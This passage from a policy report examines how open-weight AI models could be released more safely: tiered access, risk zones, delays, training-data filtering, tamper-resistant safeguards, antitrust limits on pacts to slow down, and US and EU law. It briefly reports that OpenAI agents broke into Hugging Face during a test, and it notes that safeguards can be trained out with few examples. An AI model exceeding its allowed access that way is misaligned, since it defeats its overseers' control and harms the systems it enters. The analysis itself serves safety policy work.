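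Someone would have to pay for the checks, the monitoring and the computers. The scheme would also depend on every approved researcher not leaking the model, because one leak has the same effect as publication, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier.

In November 2026 the consultancy Concordia AI and Z.ai published a similar scheme, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It sorts models into three zones:

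- **Green:** the developer publishes the weights, because the risk would be acceptable even if someone removed the safeguards.
- **Yellow:** the developer releases the model in stages, gives it only to vetted users, or keeps it on its own servers.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

The thresholds are lower for open models than for closed ones. They also depend on how well society could cope with misuse, so a model too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable once defences improve.

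Rules like these could break the ratchet's second link, because a model would have to pass a test of its own danger regardless of what rivals had published. But Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and only light measures for those well below, so the baseline would move as closed models improved. A model that needed thorough testing today could later need much less. They also tell developers to review whether small increases in risk have added up, which would help if developers measured the total against a fixed baseline.

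The scheme leaves loss of control off its list of risks, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Its red lines, which come from an earlier framework, do cover loss of control.

Developers would also need to agree on the tests. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against "a moving target", without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published similar models without comparable evaluations. Zhang suggests that, before testing, developers specify the attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's skills, money and time, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. That would make it harder for developers to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results.

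### How a delay works, and how one developer can end it

Delaying a model's open release gives defenders time to use the model, or at least prepare for it, before criminals can download it. The delay works only until somebody else publishes a similar model.

Suppose one developer finishes a dangerous model in January, gives it to defenders straight away and plans to publish it in July. A second developer finishes an equally capable model in March and publishes it immediately. Defenders then have two months to prepare instead of six. If the first developer still waits until July, the last four months protect hardly anyone, and it loses users to its rival.

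A delay ends when the first developer publishes, however many others wait. This is the unilateralist's curse again, so a delay is most useful to a developer with a long lead. Z.ai planned to delay GLM-5.3 by about two weeks. A developer could instead wait until maintainers had fixed most of the serious flaws its model had found. That would protect people better, but it could take many months, and a rival would be more likely to publish first.

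Sites that host models could provide a second check. Concordia AI and Z.ai point out that once developers no longer control access, identity checks and monitoring can happen mainly at hosting sites and the companies that run the models. If a developer skipped a model's tests, a site such as Hugging Face could refuse to host it, though a determined developer could distribute the file some other way.

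### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers could also make a model safer to publish by filtering the most dangerous material out of its training text. The model would then know less about how to cause harm, even if someone removed its refusals.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material about biological threats from the text they used to train models of 6.9 billion parameters. When they then tried to train the knowledge back in, the filtering substantially withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after training, had withstood less than a tenth as much. The filtering did not measurably harm the models' other abilities.

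Anthropic got a more modest result the same year. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This reduced a model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third.

Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so filtering its training data might not work as well. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone pastes into a prompt or that it finds with a search tool. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also notes that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities.

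Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. Much of what a novice would need to make a biological weapon is specialised knowledge from a limited set of papers, and few customers would miss it. Hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, and no developer would remove code from the training data of a model it hoped to sell to programmers. A model that can find flaws to fix can usually find flaws to exploit. Models also learn to hack by practising, as GLM-5.3 did, so filtering the text it was trained on would probably have made little difference.

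The abilities that matter most for loss of control are general in the same way. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face through persistence, teamwork and skill with computers, all of which developers want their models to have. So filtering could greatly weaken the biological weapons case against open release while barely affecting the last step of the ratchet argument.

### Making safeguards hard to remove

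Another approach is to build safeguards that survive further training. Ideally, removing them would cost nearly as much as training a new model.

Nobody has found a reliable way to build safeguards that users can't remove from an openly released model. Some methods try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge after training, but the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai cites research showing that they often hide the knowledge without removing it. Researchers have broken some of the best methods by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Developers can also overestimate how durable a safeguard is, because it may resist the attacks they tried but fail against others. The problem seems to get worse as models grow, because larger models show a wider gap between what they will do with safeguards and what they can do without them.

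Some researchers want to train dangerous abilities into a separate part of the model, which the developer could leave out of the public version and offer only to vetted users. So far they have shown this only in small models. Others propose encrypting the weights so that a model runs or accepts changes only with an authorised key, but nobody has demonstrated that on a frontier-scale model either.

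If one of these methods worked, a developer could publish a model and still limit what people did with it. But the method would help only with models whose developers used it. A company that wanted its model to be as easy to adapt as possible would have a commercial reason not to use it.

### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Developers that can't make open models safe could agree not to publish them, or to build them more slowly. American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. A company may slow down on its own, but competitors generally may not agree to limit output, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

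On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

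Publicly agreeing with a rival's essay is very different from signing a contract to delay a product. But the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing anything more specific, and a slowdown would need specific terms, such as which test results should trigger a pause and how long the pause should last.

State legislators Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois have asked for such an agreement. They want leading companies to pace development until safety research catches up, with independent checks, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* from Senator Wiener's office. Their request does not protect the companies from being sued.

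Bills in Congress would protect narrower kinds of cooperation. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, describes a bill that would help AI companies share information about distillation and other security threats and coordinate their responses. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a draft that would extend until 2035 a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Sharing warnings about hackers would help the companies defend their models, but these bills wouldn't let them agree to pause.

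An antitrust waiver for pauses would address the third and fifth links of the ratchet, since developers under pressure from rivals could stop together. But it could also help leading developers protect their profits or keep out newcomers. Congress could reduce that danger by allowing only government-supervised agreements on tests and on pauses that the tests trigger, while keeping the ban on agreements about prices and customers. Even then, one capable developer outside the agreement could keep going.

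### Trading legal protection for open models

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies legal protection to cooperate on safety and on countering theft and distillation. In return, companies that used this protection would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

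The think tank mainly wants to win back developers who build on Chinese models. From February 2025 to February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5%. The think tank argues that American companies publish open models too irregularly to plan around. It also wants safer alternatives to Chinese models. In tests from 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for American models. That difference matters to a business that uses a model as released, but much less to a criminal who can remove the safeguards from both countries' models.

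The trade could strengthen the ratchet by turning open release from a choice into an obligation, and a company nearing its deadline would want its evaluator to pass the model. It could also weaken the ratchet by making release depend on an outside test, which no American law now requires. The effect would depend largely on who chose the evaluators and whether a company whose model failed could miss a release without losing its protection.

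The companies might also decline because they fear that rivals would use their open models to catch up. The Manhattan Institute admits that only a narrow range of models is strong enough to compete with China's, safe enough to publish, and harmless to their developers' business.

### Open weights under European law

The EU's AI Act excuses developers of open models from some paperwork, unless a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" under the Act. Developers of those models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from hackers, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act applies to any developer that makes a model available in the EU, wherever it is based.

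A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code says developers should put safeguards in place beforehand and give users clear warnings. Someone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks can become subject to a developer's legal duties. Those duties give companies that adapt models for sale a reason to be careful, but criminals will ignore them.

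European law therefore treats open and closed models fairly evenly before release, but officials have far less power over an open model afterwards.

### Tests that leave out open models

The United States has treated open models more leniently than closed ones. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review, but it soon worked like an approval process. The Center for American Progress says that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and launched it widely only after the administration gave what Axios called "the green light".

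On 4 August the White House told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be subject to this testing, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Hess (2026) writes in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models are reportedly exempt as well. The administration had no plans to publish the rules, so outsiders can't check the details.

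The argument for the exemption is practical. The US government can't easily make a Chinese company submit a model in advance, and once the weights are public, the government's own experts can download and test them, as they did with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. But if the results are bad, the government can only warn people by then.

The exemption also gives developers a reason to publish their weights. A company that keeps its model closed may have to wait for the government's approval, even though it could still withdraw the model, while a company that publishes the weights does not have to wait. The export rule that exempted open-weight models from licensing was similar. The exemption probably won't persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to publish their best models, because they earn far more by selling access to them, but it could matter to a smaller American company deciding whether to publish.

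### Bills before Congress

No American law yet requires a developer to get approval before publishing a model's weights. As of early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier models, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. A fourth proposal deals with shutting systems down.

| Proposal | Main power | What it could do about open weights |
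|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Government can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Stop its developer from distributing it further |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Stop a dangerous model before anyone downloads it |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government testers work inside companies, and officials can block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow | Stop a release, or slow the training that leads to it |
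| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must keep the ability to shut down their systems | Very little, since no developer can shut down other people's copies |

Under the July version of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), publishing the weights of an existing model can count as a substantial change that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. An emergency order on a model would also cover altered versions of it and later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly working with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

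The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also affects the ratchet. One part excludes information that people can get from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer couldn't excuse dangerous information by pointing to a rival's chatbot, so this part works much like a fixed baseline. Another part covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", but lacks the qualification about foundation models. A lawyer could argue that a rival's open model had made the help publicly available. If a court agreed, one release could lower the legal standard for the next. Congress could prevent this by adding the qualification to that part too.

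The bill's independent assessments would also not cover some developers, probably including many publishers of open models. They apply only to companies that, within three years, have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the revised version would let states keep stricter laws, based on a summary from November, but the full text had not yet appeared.

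The AI Kill Switch Act has similar gaps. It covers a company that offers its system to others only if the company earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year, and no company can have earned that from a newly published model. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, although the attack on Hugging Face, which helped inspire the bill, began in a test.

An older, more explicit bill, proposed in 2025, would forbid developers from releasing the most powerful models, including as open source, unless they were taking part in a federal evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

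Powers that apply before release work best for open-weight models. This favours the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, although they would also require more time and paperwork from developers. Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate, accepts that companies can't solve the problem alone. He blames the profit motive and a worldwide "collective action problem" in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

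None of these bills is close to becoming law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump still opposes anything that might hold the industry back, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If open models stay about four months behind closed ones, models as capable as today's best closed ones would have been available to download for more than a year by then.

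### Would strict rules just move open development abroad?

The usual objection to national rules is that developers in other countries would ignore them. If America restricted open release, the world would turn to Chinese models, as Hedlin warns, and criminals could still download whatever models they wanted.

The objection is strong against a broad ban but weaker against a rule that covers only the few models above a danger threshold. American companies could still publish everything below it, including most models that businesses want. Chinese models also overtook American ones in downloads while the United States had no law against open release. American companies kept their best models closed largely because they could sell them.

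Unpredictable rules may do more damage than strict ones. In an August letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026), a group of senators told the administration that its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" was giving customers more reason to choose Chinese open-weight models. They asked officials to work with Congress on a proper framework. Such customers fear events like the temporary shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June.

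A rule for American companies would still gain some time, because the strongest models are American. If one of those companies published its best model, criminals everywhere would get its abilities about four months sooner. Without China's participation, the rule could delay their access by roughly four months at most.

There are small signs that Chinese developers might accept limits. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 and then helped write a framework that tells developers to suspend dangerous releases. A Chinese national standards committee has called for stronger safety measures for open-source AI. None of these steps sets a binding limit, and Chinese companies would worry about American rivals just as American companies worry about them.

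An agreement between the two countries not to publish certain models would be easier to check than an agreement to train more slowly. Checking a promise about training requires inspectors inside companies or data centres, while anyone can see when a company posts a model's weights online. Each side could therefore be fairly confident that the other was complying, unless someone leaked a model anonymously. But the first clear evidence of a violation would come only after people around the world had started downloading the model.
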